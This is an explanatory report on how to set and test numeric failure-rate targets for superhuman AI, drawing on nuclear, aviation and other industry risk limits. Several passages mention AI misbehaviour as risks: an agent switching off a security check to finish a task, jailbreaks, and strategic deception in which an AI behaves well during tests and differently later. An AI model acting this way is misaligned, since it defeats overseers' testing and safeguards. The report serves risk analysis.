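# How Reliable Must Aligned Superhuman AI Be? Setting and Testing Numeric Failure Targets

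## What a failure-rate target for advanced AI would measure

A failure-rate target is a numeric limit on how often a system may cause serious harm. Regulators set such limits for nuclear reactors and airliners, and engineers then have to show that a design meets them. For an advanced AI system, the target might be "fewer than one failure per ten million hours of work" or "less than a one in ten thousand chance of catastrophe in any year". Converting one into the other requires knowing how many copies of the system run, for how long, and whether they tend to fail together.

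### Why an aligned system can still fail

An AI system is ordinarily called aligned if its goals and dispositions match what its developers and overseers intend, so that it usually behaves as they want. Writers differ on how much this demands. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, an essay from an online forum on AI risk, sets a fairly modest standard of "robust reasonable compliance", which does not require the system to love humanity. A superhuman system is better than the most capable people at most intellectual work, and usually much faster. Overseers cannot check such a system by redoing its work, and its bad decisions can have much wider effects than a chatbot's bad answer.

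An aligned, superhuman AI can still make mistakes. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out multi-step work on its own, may have good goals but delete the only copy of a database because it wrongly believes that a backup exists. More capable systems probably make fewer such mistakes per task, but people also give them more important tasks.

Unusual inputs can also cause failures. In the discussion of *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a forum essay by a physicist who turned to alignment research, the author distinguished reliability from robustness. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) A car may perform correctly 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but only 10% of the time, or never, in cold rain. The author thinks language models are similar: dependable at a specific task in a specific situation,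 but liable to behave erratically in strange ones. The author added that nobody had yet made a model immune to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A failure rate therefore describes a system under particular conditions, and a rate measured in testing may not hold when conditions change.

Training also leaves flaws. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and when raters reward the wrong thing, the model learns some of it. People disagree about how much this matters. Image classifiers can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty wrong labels for every right one, as long as the right label is slightly more common than any single wrong one. This suggests that models can tolerate scattered rating errors, but it is less reassuring about a bias that most raters share, because the wrong label is then the most common one.

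Finally, a system's goal may be nearly right but still slightly wrong. For example, a system that obeys the letter of a list of prohibitions can find loopholes in it. Some alignment writers think human values are fragile, so that a slightly wrong goal could lose almost everything people care about. Others think this is badly overstated. Either way, a slightly wrong goal tends to produce the same bad action in every copy of the system whenever the same situation arises, unlike a random fault.

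### The terms, with small numbers

Suppose a company runs 500 copies of a bookkeeping agent together as a *fleet*, and each copy handles 20 invoices. The fleet pays two fraudulent invoices, and the money is lost. A *failure* is an action or sequence of actions by an AI system that causes harm its overseers would not accept, so each of these payments is a failure. *Exposure* is the number of occasions for failure, counted in actions, hours, deployments or years. Here it is 10,000 invoices. The estimated *probability* of failure is 2 in 10,000, or 0.02%, per invoice.

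The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next unit of exposure, given no failure so far. For a copy that has made no mistake yet, the hazard rate is 1 in 5,000 on the next invoice, and the probability of at least one mistake in a new batch of 20 is about 0.4%. The hazard rate can change over time. It may drop to 1 in 50,000 once the developers fix a bug, and jump again when fraudsters learn a new trick.

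Engineers often count reliability in *nines*. Three nines is 99.9% success, or one failure in 1,000, and each further nine cuts failures tenfold. The habit comes from computing, where five nines of uptime allows a server about five minutes of outage a year. A count of nines means little without a unit. In a comment on the forum essay *AI demands unprecedented reliability*, one reader worked out that human drivers crash roughly once in 100,000 miles and pass several curves or other hazards in each mile, which is around six nines per hazard. The same driving is five nines per mile.

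An engineer who had worked on large cloud systems commented on the high-reliability essay that, after about three nines, each improvement in reliability requires far greater sacrifices than the last, including leaving out features and making changes slowly.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. If the company adds a checker that stops nine in ten fraudulent payments, the residual risk falls from 1 in 5,000 invoices to 1 in 50,000. *Tolerable risk* is the highest probability of a given harm that a society or regulator will accept. A *risk budget* divides a total tolerable probability among systems, causes or periods. For example, a regulator might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a *catastrophic failure*, meaning one that does very large and permanent harm. It could allot 1 in 5,000 to each of four developers and reserve the remaining 1 in 5,000 for causes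 nobody has foreseen.

### Unfinished tasks and harmful acts

Most published reliability figures for AI count finished tasks. The best known come from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks an AI agent can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that the model Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

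This figure measures capability and has almost no bearing on a failure target. METR's task lengths are typically those at which a model succeeds half the time. In a passage reposted on the website Ftrain, Anthropic made a related point about an earlier result of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, saying that the test shows what a model can do in an idealized setting with no real-world consequences. In such a setting, an agent that gives up without doing damage can receive the same score as one that wrecks the project.

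Imagine an agent that attempts 1,000 tasks and finishes 700. Of the 300 it does not finish, 299 end in an error message or in work that the user throws away, and one ends with a corrupted customer file. In one of the 700 finished tasks, the agent switched off a security check to get the job done. The completion rate is 70% and the rate of harmful failure is 0.2%, with half of the harmful failures in tasks counted as successes. A developer who raised completion to 99% would still not know whether harm had gone up or down. In some jobs, such as controlling an insulin pump, not finishing is itself the harm. Developers and outside testers have begun to measure misbehaviour directly, but such rates are still much rarer than completion scores.

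Counting harm also partly avoids the objection that nobody can fully specify what an advanced AI should do. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2022 that the field should write a specification, perhaps hundreds of pages long, with required behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for each area of use. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* replied that a bridge designer knows exactly what a bridge must do, whereas nobody can write down in advance what an AI should do all day while it founds and runs a new kind of company. A target for harm requires a list of outcomes to prevent instead of a full specification. One commenter recommended the methods of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, which start from unwanted outcomes and the conditions that make them possible.

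The essay anticipated a version of this. It argued that even for a rule as short as "don't break the law", nobody has the kind of understanding that lets an engineer predict how a bridge will behave under load. That seems right. A harm target is fairly easy to write, but it is much harder to show that a system meets it.

### How much exposure there is

Adam Fry, who leads consumer products at OpenAI, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in November 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. The number of people may be lower because someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, as Radar Digital noted in *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026).

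The message counts are older than the user count. Newsio's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025) reported more than 3 billion messages a day in August 2025. The software vendor Panto, drawing on a paper by OpenAI, reported 18 billion a week in July 2025, or about 26 a week per user. If people still write at those rates, 1.2 billion users send between four and five billion messages a day. A model that caused unacceptable harm once in a million messages, which is six nines of reliability, would then fail more than 4,000 times a day, though most of those failures would presumably be small.

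Companies also publish the number of tokens, or word fragments, that their models process, but these totals are a poor measure of exposure. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* explains that token totals mostly track computing effort, and a model that reasons longer about one question uses more tokens without creating more occasions for harm.

Agents matter more than messages for the worst outcomes because they act, but they are harder to count. People's Daily Online's *AIエージェント495万超が稼働中 AIが自ら仕事をこなす時代に* (2026) reports more than 4.95 million agents in operation. Any such total depends heavily on what counts as an agent.

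Estimates of capacity are much higher. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected 2025–2027 shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarce part in AI chips, to estimate how many chips could be made, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. They counted each continuously running session as one agent. The hardware could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, the central estimate was 1.9 billion agents at once.

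That projection is how many the chips could run, and demand may be lower. Still, it is in the range forecasters had discussed earlier. *Counting AGIs*, a forum post that collected such guesses, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. A hundred million agents running for a year accumulate 876 billion hours. At one failure per billion hours, they would fail nearly 900 times a year.

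Published figures also exclude the agents that AI companies run internally, some of which help build the next model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of that work AI does and how well people can oversee and interrupt the agents doing it.

### The question as forum writers posed it

The question of how many alignment errors humanity could survive arose on the forums as a challenge to pessimists. One pessimistic argument assumed that an AGI with even one mistake in its alignment would be unaligned. A commenter called this the weakest step and asked how much alignment would be enough, given the system's capability and how long it had to run. As an example, the commenter calculated that for humanity to have a 50% chance of surviving ten years alongside a superhuman AI, the AI must have at least a 0.99981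 probability of getting through each day without fatal failure.

A 50% chance of surviving ten years is a very loose standard, and it corresponds to a daily hazard of about 1 in 5,300. For a 99.9% chance over the same period, the daily hazard has to be below about 1 in 3.6 million. Both figures assume that the hazard stays the same every day, and there is little reason to expect that for a system that learns and meets new situations.

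Another participant asked why, if the digit classifiers can tolerate so many bad labels, biased human ratings should lead to extinction and not to slightly worse performance. The participant also asked how many errors would be fatal, and at what level of capability. A respondent had never seen a convincing answer, and thought the answer depended on whether errors are independent. If each action carries a separate chance of disaster, the system must be nearly perfect. But a system that reflects on its goals might notice that a plan to kill everyone is very inconsistent with its other decisions, and look for the mistake. The respondent would therefore be more afraid of an AI that could not reflect than of one that could, and wanted to ask how large an error the system's goals could tolerate while they were forming.

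*AI demands unprecedented reliability* takes a stricter position, arguing that AI must be more reliable than any past technology because people will depend on it more. AI will eventually meet every kind of situation, so a safety method that works in most of them is bound to fail in some, and a perfect record so far is necessary but not sufficient. The essay gives no numeric target and describes the sufficient level of reliability as a guess.

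A more hopeful commenter on the high-reliability essay supposed that 99.9% of AI personas are aligned, or that all of them are aligned 99.9% of the time. The problem then resembles building reliable institutions out of unreliable people, which is already fairly well understood. The two cases need different remedies, because aligned personas can monitor the one in a thousand that is misaligned, but if every persona is occasionally misaligned, the monitors will sometimes fail too.

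### From a tolerable risk to a working target

Turning the forum question into a target that someone could enforce takes roughly seven steps.

1. Decide the tolerable risk, which is a political and moral choice as much as a technical one.
2. Choose the unit: an action, an hour, a deployment, or the whole life of a system.
3. Work out how failures accumulate over many steps and many copies. Copies of one model share its flaws, so they may all fail at once.
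4. Weight failures by severity. A thousand misdirected payments and one engineered epidemic do not belong in the same tally.
5. Allow for correction, by people or by the AI itself, where a failure comes to light in time.
6. Test whether the system meets the number before it goes into use.
7. Track failures in operation, with a rule agreed beforehand for when to stop.

There are two reasons to doubt this procedure. One is *strategic deception*, in which an AI behaves well when it expects a check so that it can act differently later. Unlike a brake pad on a test rig, an AI may know that it is being tested, and then even a million clean trials may show only how it behaves in trials. The other is *deep uncertainty*, in which experts cannot agree on the model or the probabilities needed to compute a risk. There is no record of past superhuman systems from which to estimate a failure rate, so a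 figure such as one in a million per year might rest on little more than the judgement of whoever chose it.

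## How nuclear and aviation regulators set numeric safety goals

Nuclear and aviation regulators also used judgement to set their numbers, but they wrote down how they got from a tolerable risk to a figure engineers could use, and operators have run reactors and airliners under those figures for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started from the risks of death that people living near a reactor already faced, and British aviation officials started from the airliner crash rate of the 1960s.

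### The American reactor goals of 1986

American law requires "adequate protection" of the public from reactors but does not define it. In the industry's first two decades, engineers designed reactors to withstand a set of severe accidents, with wide margins and several barriers, but nobody calculated the risk that remained. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study introduced a way to calculate it for American power reactors, called *probabilistic risk assessment*. Analysts list the events that could begin an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. They work out which pumps, valves and operators would then be needed, and combine the failure rates into a yearly probability for each bad outcome. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the president's commission of inquiry told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain more clearly how safe it wanted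 reactors to be.

*Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an August 2025 NRC history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, describes the early proposals. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute proposed capping a person's yearly risk of death at 1 in 10,000, roughly the risk people accept in routine living, with a design target 10,000 times lower. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, suggested 1 in 100,000 for the person most exposed. The NRC published a draft in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years, and issued the final policy in August 1986.

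The policy has two goals in words. People near a plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health, and the risk to society should be no worse than that of other practical ways of generating electricity. Two numeric objectives show whether a plant meets them:

- For an average person within one mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
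- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 expresses these as annual risks of 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer death. Multiplying these risks by 1,000 gives background rates of about 5 accidental deaths and 20 cancer deaths a year for every 10,000 people.

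The commissioners chose 0.1% because they thought it low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry, but they added that a risk above it would not necessarily be significant. The goals do not cover sabotage, whose risk nobody knew how to measure, or contaminated land. Both objectives limit the risk to an individual, so a plant beside a city can meet the same test as one beside a village, though an accident near the city could kill many more people.

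### From deaths to damaged cores

Deaths ten miles from a reactor depend on wind, evacuation and medical care as well as on the reactor, so a designer needs a figure that describes only the plant. In 1987 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of experts, proposed a hierarchy with qualitative goals at the top, followed by health objectives, limits on radioactive releases, and measures of plant performance.

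The main measure for a plant is *core damage frequency*, the estimated yearly probability that a reactor's fuel is severely damaged. The 1983 trial version of the policy limited the probability of a large core melt to 1 in 10,000 a year. The commissioners dropped this limit from the 1986 text, then endorsed it in 1990 as a useful benchmark.

The release limit took longer to settle. The 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define "large". NRC staff spent years trying to define it, then concluded in 1993 that any definition, combined with the one-in-a-million limit, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The commissioners let them stop. In 1997 the staff turned to *large early release*, an escape of radioactive material that could harm people nearby before they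 have time to evacuate. They used existing risk assessments to work backwards from the prompt-death objective to a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year.

The figures are roughly consistent with one another. If core damage happens once in 10,000 reactor-years and the containment building fails early in one in ten of these accidents, a large early release happens once in 100,000 reactor-years. If that release gives an average person within a mile a 1 in 20 chance of dying, the person's yearly risk is 1 in 2 million, which is the prompt-death objective.

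None of these numbers is a condition of a reactor's licence. In 1990 the commissioners judged that risk estimates were still too uncertain for that. The NRC uses the goals mainly to judge whether its regulations are strict enough for reactors as a class, and whether a new requirement is worth imposing on existing plants. It also uses the core damage and early release figures when an operator wants to change a plant. If the plant's early release figure is above 1 in 100,000, the operator should propose only changes that lower it or leave it unchanged. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) described the policy as an influence on regulatory actions, not a regulation.

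Yearly averages can also hide brief periods of high risk. NRC staff (1998) gave the example of a shutdown in which operators partly drain the cooling system, and suggested a separate goal for such periods.

### Two lines in Britain

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which then regulated nuclear sites, set two risk thresholds in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988, revised in 1992). *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the scheme to other industries. A yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is intolerable except in extraordinary circumstances. A yearly chance below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and regulators do not usually press for further reductions.

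Between the lines, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This duty is legally binding, while the lines are guidance. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Suppose a plant exposes each of 100 neighbours to a 1 in 50,000 yearly risk of death, and a filter would halve that risk. Over 30 years the filter would prevent 0.03 deaths on average. British officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so the benefit is worth about £60,000. A filter costing £150,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but an inspector could still insist on it, because a cost two and a half times the benefit may not count as grossly disproportionate.

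The NRC's advisers had proposed a similar scheme in 1980, with an upper limit and a lower goal for each risk and a duty to keep reducing risk where the cost was reasonable. The commissioners adopted single figures instead. Under their 1983 trial policy, staff were to stop weighing further improvements against cost once a plant met all the objectives. In practice, the American number is closer to a stopping point, while the upper British number is a limit with a duty to get well below it. The American objectives are still close to Britain's lower figure of one in a million. The prompt-death objective is half that figure, and the cancer objective is twice it.

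British nuclear inspectors also have targets for accidents that kill many people at once, which the American objectives lack. For an accident causing 100 or more deaths, the upper level is 1 in 100,000 a year for a site and the lower is 1 in 10 million.

### American changes in 2025 and 2026

As of August 2025, the 1986 policy statement had not been changed. In 2001 the commissioners rejected a revision that would have added the core damage and early release figures. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to license reactors faster, and it has been rewriting many of the rules related to the goals.

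*As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the NRC wants to end the duty to keep everyday radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", the American counterpart of Britain's ALARP. The maximum doses would stay, with stricter precautions as a worker's dose approaches them. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change removes ambiguity without lowering the standard. Operators would still have less reason to reduce doses already well under the limit.

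The NRC's new licensing route for advanced reactors, Part 53, gives applicants more say in choosing the numbers. According to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear*, applicants propose their own overall risk measures and performance objectives, and risk assessment becomes central to the application instead of a supplement. The NRC must still find the measures acceptable, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). The NRC also changed a proposal about health objectives before issuing the final rule, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*.

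Other changes concern procedure more than risk levels. In October, gHale (2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*) reported that the first major reactor rule completed under Trump's order lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors. A much larger overhaul, 553 pages long, was still a proposal in July (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

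### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Aviation regulators accept a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour for a failure that would bring down an airliner. The figure comes from the British Civil Aviation Authority's work on the supersonic Concorde in the 1960s and the general British rules that followed. This history is in an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular that advises manufacturers on how to show that their systems are safe.

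1. Officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
2. They roughly estimated that 10% of these accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, and not from other causes such as pilot error. Systems could therefore cause one severe accident per 10 million hours.
3. Showing that all the hazards in an aircraft added up to less than this proved laborious. Officials assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible *failure conditions* of the catastrophic kind, such as losing all control of pitch, and gave each an equal share.

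The resulting risk budget is 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion per flight hour. Only the 10⁻⁶ was based on how often aircraft had crashed. The 0.1 was a rough estimate, and the 100 was an assumption that made the paperwork manageable.

In aviation, a failure condition is "catastrophic" if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. This is a lower threshold than the word implies for AI. The FAA allows less severe failures to happen more often.

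The FAA adopted the figure in 1982. Aircraft were gaining more systems that were essential to safe flight, and the agency wanted to ensure that these additions would not make crashes more likely. The public was already flying at a known accident rate, so the agency did not have to decide from first principles how many deaths were tolerable.

### What the average covers

The unit is the *average probability per flight hour*. The FAA defines it as the number of times a failure condition is expected to occur across all aircraft of a type over their entire lives, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Engineers normally calculate it from one typical flight. If a condition has a probability of 8 in a billion on a typical four-hour flight, its average is 2 in a billion per hour.

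A fault in an automatic landing system is dangerous mainly during the few minutes when the plane is near the ground. Averaging its probability over a ten-hour flight would make it look ten times safer than on a one-hour flight. For such brief dangers, the FAA applies its hourly limit to each flight as if the flight had lasted one hour.

The limit applies to each failure condition separately, so the total risk across a fleet is much larger. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. A single condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.09 times on average, so it would probably never happen. But 100 conditions at the limit would cause about nine crashes. Most conditions are presumably well below it. The FAA says its figures are not goals for the accident rate, and it has kept them because aircraft systems in service have remained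 acceptably safe.

If all 100 conditions were at the limit, an aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would have a 3 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic system failure each year. That is three times the reactor benchmark for core damage of 1 in 10,000, even though the aviation limit of one in a billion sounds far stricter.

### Rules that need no probability

The regulation requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", and the FAA uses one in a billion as a guide to what that means. A manufacturer that calculates a probability this low may still not have complied if experience shows that the failure can happen.

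A separate rule forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Designers must assume that each part will fail and show that the aircraft survives. The FAA treats a group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. This rule covers *common-cause failures*, in which a shared flaw makes several components fail together. Three hydraulic systems give little protection if one burst engine can cut all their pipes. By the same reasoning, three copies of an AI model that check each other's work would probably count as one component.

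Backups can also fail without anyone noticing. Until recently, American rules allowed the FAA to certify an aircraft in which one hidden failure plus one new failure could cause a crash. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) tightened the rules after accidents that resulted partly from weak standards for hidden failures. Manufacturers must first remove such combinations where practical, then limit the risk from the rest. For example, if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a backup valve has already failed, the main valve may fail at most once in a million hours, which keeps the chance of losing both to one in a billion per hour.

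In some areas the FAA does not ask for a probability. It considers errors by pilots or mechanics infeasible to quantify, so pilots, engineers and other specialists judge whether a crew would notice a warning and have time to act on it. The FAA also exempts much of the equipment for evacuating passengers from probability estimates, because too many different situations can lead to an evacuation to calculate the odds. It specifies design features or reliability tests for that equipment instead.

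### Why software has no failure rate

The maker of a hydraulic pump can count how many pumps wear out and fail over millions of hours. Software does not wear out, but a programming error is present from the first flight in every aircraft that runs the program. The error has the same effect whenever the inputs that trigger it occur, so how often it causes trouble depends on how often those inputs occur. If engineers knew which inputs they were, they would fix the error.

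Testing cannot settle the question for a complex system either. The FAA explains that engineers may be unable to identify every state the system can be in, or there may be too many states to test. The FAA therefore accepts *development assurance*, a planned effort to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, the design and the code. The worse the effects of a malfunction would be, the more rigorous this work has to be.

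For software, manufacturers generally follow DO-178, a standard from the industry body RTCA. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. The current edition, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. Developers trace each requirement to the code and the tests. At level A, tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The standard does not equate any level with a failure rate, so meeting the level A objectives does not show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours.

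This is evidence of careful work, but only indirect evidence of how often the software will fail. The approach would also be hard to apply to a large AI model, because nobody wrote the model's behaviour line by line from requirements that an inspector could trace.

### Figures in other industries

Other fields use numbers in similarly varied ways. The American Society of Civil Engineers' standard ASCE 7 sets an earthquake target for buildings. The US Bureau of Reclamation has guidelines for deciding which of its many large dams in the western states to repair. The FAA limits the danger that rocket launches pose to the public. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in industry, such as an automatic shut-off valve in a chemical plant.

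| Field | Figure | What it applies to | How people use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors | 1 in 10,000 a year | Severe core damage at one reactor | Benchmark, not a licence condition |
| UK hazardous industries | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year | Death of a member of the public | Upper and lower lines, with a legal duty to reduce risk |
| Airliners | 1 in a billion per flight hour | One catastrophic failure condition | Guideline, alongside the ban on single failures |
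| Buildings | 1% in 50 years | Collapse of an ordinary building in an earthquake | Built into the design maps that engineers follow |
| Dams | 1 in 10,000 a year | Failure of one dam | Guideline for deciding on repairs |
| Rocket launches | 1 in 10,000 per launch for the public as a whole, 1 in a million for any one person | Expected number of serious injuries or deaths, and one person's risk | Legal limit for a licence |
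| Industrial safety systems | From 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000 | Failure of a safety function when a plant needs it | Designers choose a level to suit the hazard |

The building target works out at about 1 in 5,000 a year, so the yearly figures for one building, one dam and one reactor are within a factor of two of each other. The harm is very different, though, because a collapsed building or a failed dam can kill everyone in its path, while core damage may kill nobody if the containment holds.

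A structural engineer may never see the 1% target, because committees of specialists have already used it to calculate how much shaking a building in each place should withstand, and the engineer designs for that. IEC 61508 treats software separately, as aviation practice does. Its numeric ranges apply to random hardware faults, while designers guard against software mistakes by following stricter methods at higher safety levels.

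### What made the numbers workable

Reactor and aircraft engineers can list most of the ways their machines fail. An aircraft manufacturer goes through each function, such as steering or braking, and asks what would happen if it stopped or malfunctioned. The lists are never complete, and in 1987 the NRC's advisers warned that gaps in the analysis were inevitable. But a valve can fail in only a few ways, such as sticking open, sticking shut or leaking, while an AI agent with access to a company's computers can do harm in ways that nobody has listed.

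Engineers could also measure the failure rates of parts such as pumps, switches and generators, which fail often enough to provide data. Analysts could then combine those rates to estimate the probability of a rare disaster. The data are still rough, and the FAA treats a result within a factor of three of one in a billion as close enough. It expects extra caution in the analysis or design of systems too new to have a record.

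Past safety data stayed relevant because systems changed slowly. A manufacturer can often cite the service record of a similar system that regulators approved years earlier. The rules change slowly too. The FAA dates its previous criteria for system safety to 1970, and it took 14 years to turn a working group's 2010 recommendations on hidden failures into a final rule. AI developers release new models several times a year, and one model's record may be little help in predicting how the next will perform.

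Finally, regulators rather than manufacturers set the numeric goals. The NRC held workshops, took public comments and tried out its goals for two years. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, so a manufacturer cannot loosen the limit when its design falls short. Under Part 53, a company proposes its own risk measures but still needs the NRC's agreement before it can build.

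## Deciding how much catastrophic risk from AI is tolerable

No regulator appears to have set a maximum probability for an AI catastrophe. A computer scientist, economists, a group of forecasters and a former refinery engineer have proposed limits ranging from one in a billion a year to 1% a month for each company. Over a year, the loosest limit allows about 100 million times as much risk as the strictest. Much of the gap comes from whether people start with a limit from another industry, the number of people who could die, the natural risk of extinction, or what humanity would gain by taking the risk.

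### Borrowing a limit from industry

MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, written by a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer, starts with the risks accepted at refineries. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, but the views in the essay are the engineer's own. Managers at well-run American oil and gas companies routinely accept at most a very roughly 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of one death from a single source, about the same as the average American's chance of dying in a car crash. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, and crewed launches fail closer to 1% of the time, but the astronauts know this and choose to fly.

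For AI, the engineer used a 2023 survey of experts whose median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. That is at least 500 times the refinery level. The engineer admitted that the figures are not directly comparable, because the survey covers a whole field rather than one project in one year, and the comparison leaves out AI's benefits. But even a 5% risk spread over 50 years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the refinery level.

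The refinery figure also applies to a single death. When an accident could poison a nearby city, assessors in the same industry demand a much lower probability and several layers of protection.

### Scaling for the number of people

The simplest way to scale a risk limit to larger death tolls is to keep the expected number of deaths constant. If a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of one death is tolerable, the yearly limit for killing eight billion people is 1 in 80 trillion. Nobody could show that a technology meets such a limit, and it is far below most guesses at the natural risk of extinction.

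Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, lowered the acceptable risk much less steeply as the harm grew. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he supposed that an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year. He concluded that the limit for extinction should be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

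The extinction limit depends heavily on the starting benchmark. The American benchmark for severe core damage is 1 in 10,000 a year, which is 1,000 times looser than Russell's meltdown figure. Dividing it by the same factor of 10 to 100 gives an extinction limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. The factor is also a judgement, since extinction would kill far more than 100 times as many people as a meltdown.

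Limits on individual risk can be applied to extinction without scaling. Extinction kills everyone, so each person's yearly risk of dying in it equals the yearly probability that it happens. The American goal for prompt death near a nuclear reactor would therefore allow a 1 in 2 million chance of extinction a year. But many people think extinction would be much worse than the same number of separate deaths, and limits on individual risk don't account for this.

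### Comparing with natural risks

Russell reached a similar number in a different way in December 2025, in pretrial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. He thought humanity would accept a risk closer to 1 in 100 million a year.

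This at least compares extinction with extinction, but it doesn't explain why people should accept a man-made risk as large as the natural one. Governments pay for telescopes to find dangerous asteroids, which suggests that they don't want to accept the natural risk either. Nuclear precedents are stricter. The American reactor goals allow 0.1% of the background risk, which would turn Russell's figure into 1 in 100 billion. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) points out that Chauncey Starr's design target for reactors was about a hundredth of the lowest natural risk. Applying that ratio to Russell's figure would give 1 in 10 billion.

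Leading figures in AI put the actual risk far above any of these limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of catastrophic harm at 25%, and Google's Sundar Pichai has said 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%, and that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has estimated 10% to 20%.

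Russell said in the interview that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. His own limits imply a larger gap, because a 10% to 25% risk spread over ten years is 1% to 3% a year, which is at least a million times his looser limit.

### Compton's three in a million

In the essay for MIRI, the engineer also revived a limit from the Manhattan Project. Some of the project's scientists worried that a nuclear bomb might set off fusion in the nitrogen of the atmosphere and kill all life on Earth. Before they had done the calculations, the physicist Arthur Compton decided that he would leave the project if the probability of this was higher than 3 in a million, because he thought it better to risk the Nazis getting the bomb first.

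Compton's limit applied to a single event. Spread over a decade of AI development, it would allow a risk of about 1 in 3 million a year, which is 30 times looser than Russell's 1 in 100 million. Compton's figure was not derived from anything, but it is evidence against the claim that a race makes strict limits unrealistic, because he chose it during a war against a rival he had good reason to fear. He could also expect to find out whether the risk met his limit, since physicists understood the relevant laws well enough to calculate it, whereas AI researchers have no comparable theory.

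The engineer doubted that AI could meet the limit. In the essay's very rough estimate, an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a massive investment in alignment research would cut it by another factor of 10. Together, they would reduce a 5% risk to between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,000, which is still about 17 to 170 times Compton's figure.

### When a higher risk could be worth taking

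All these limits ignore what people might gain. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighed faster economic growth against the risk of extinction. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposed that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption per person by a fraction *g* and carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. Society should keep using the AI until

v(c) = g / δ

where *c* is consumption per person and *v(c)* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* is currently around 6. If AI brings 10% growth, a year of it is worth a risk of at most 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%. At a risk of 2% a year, society should not start.

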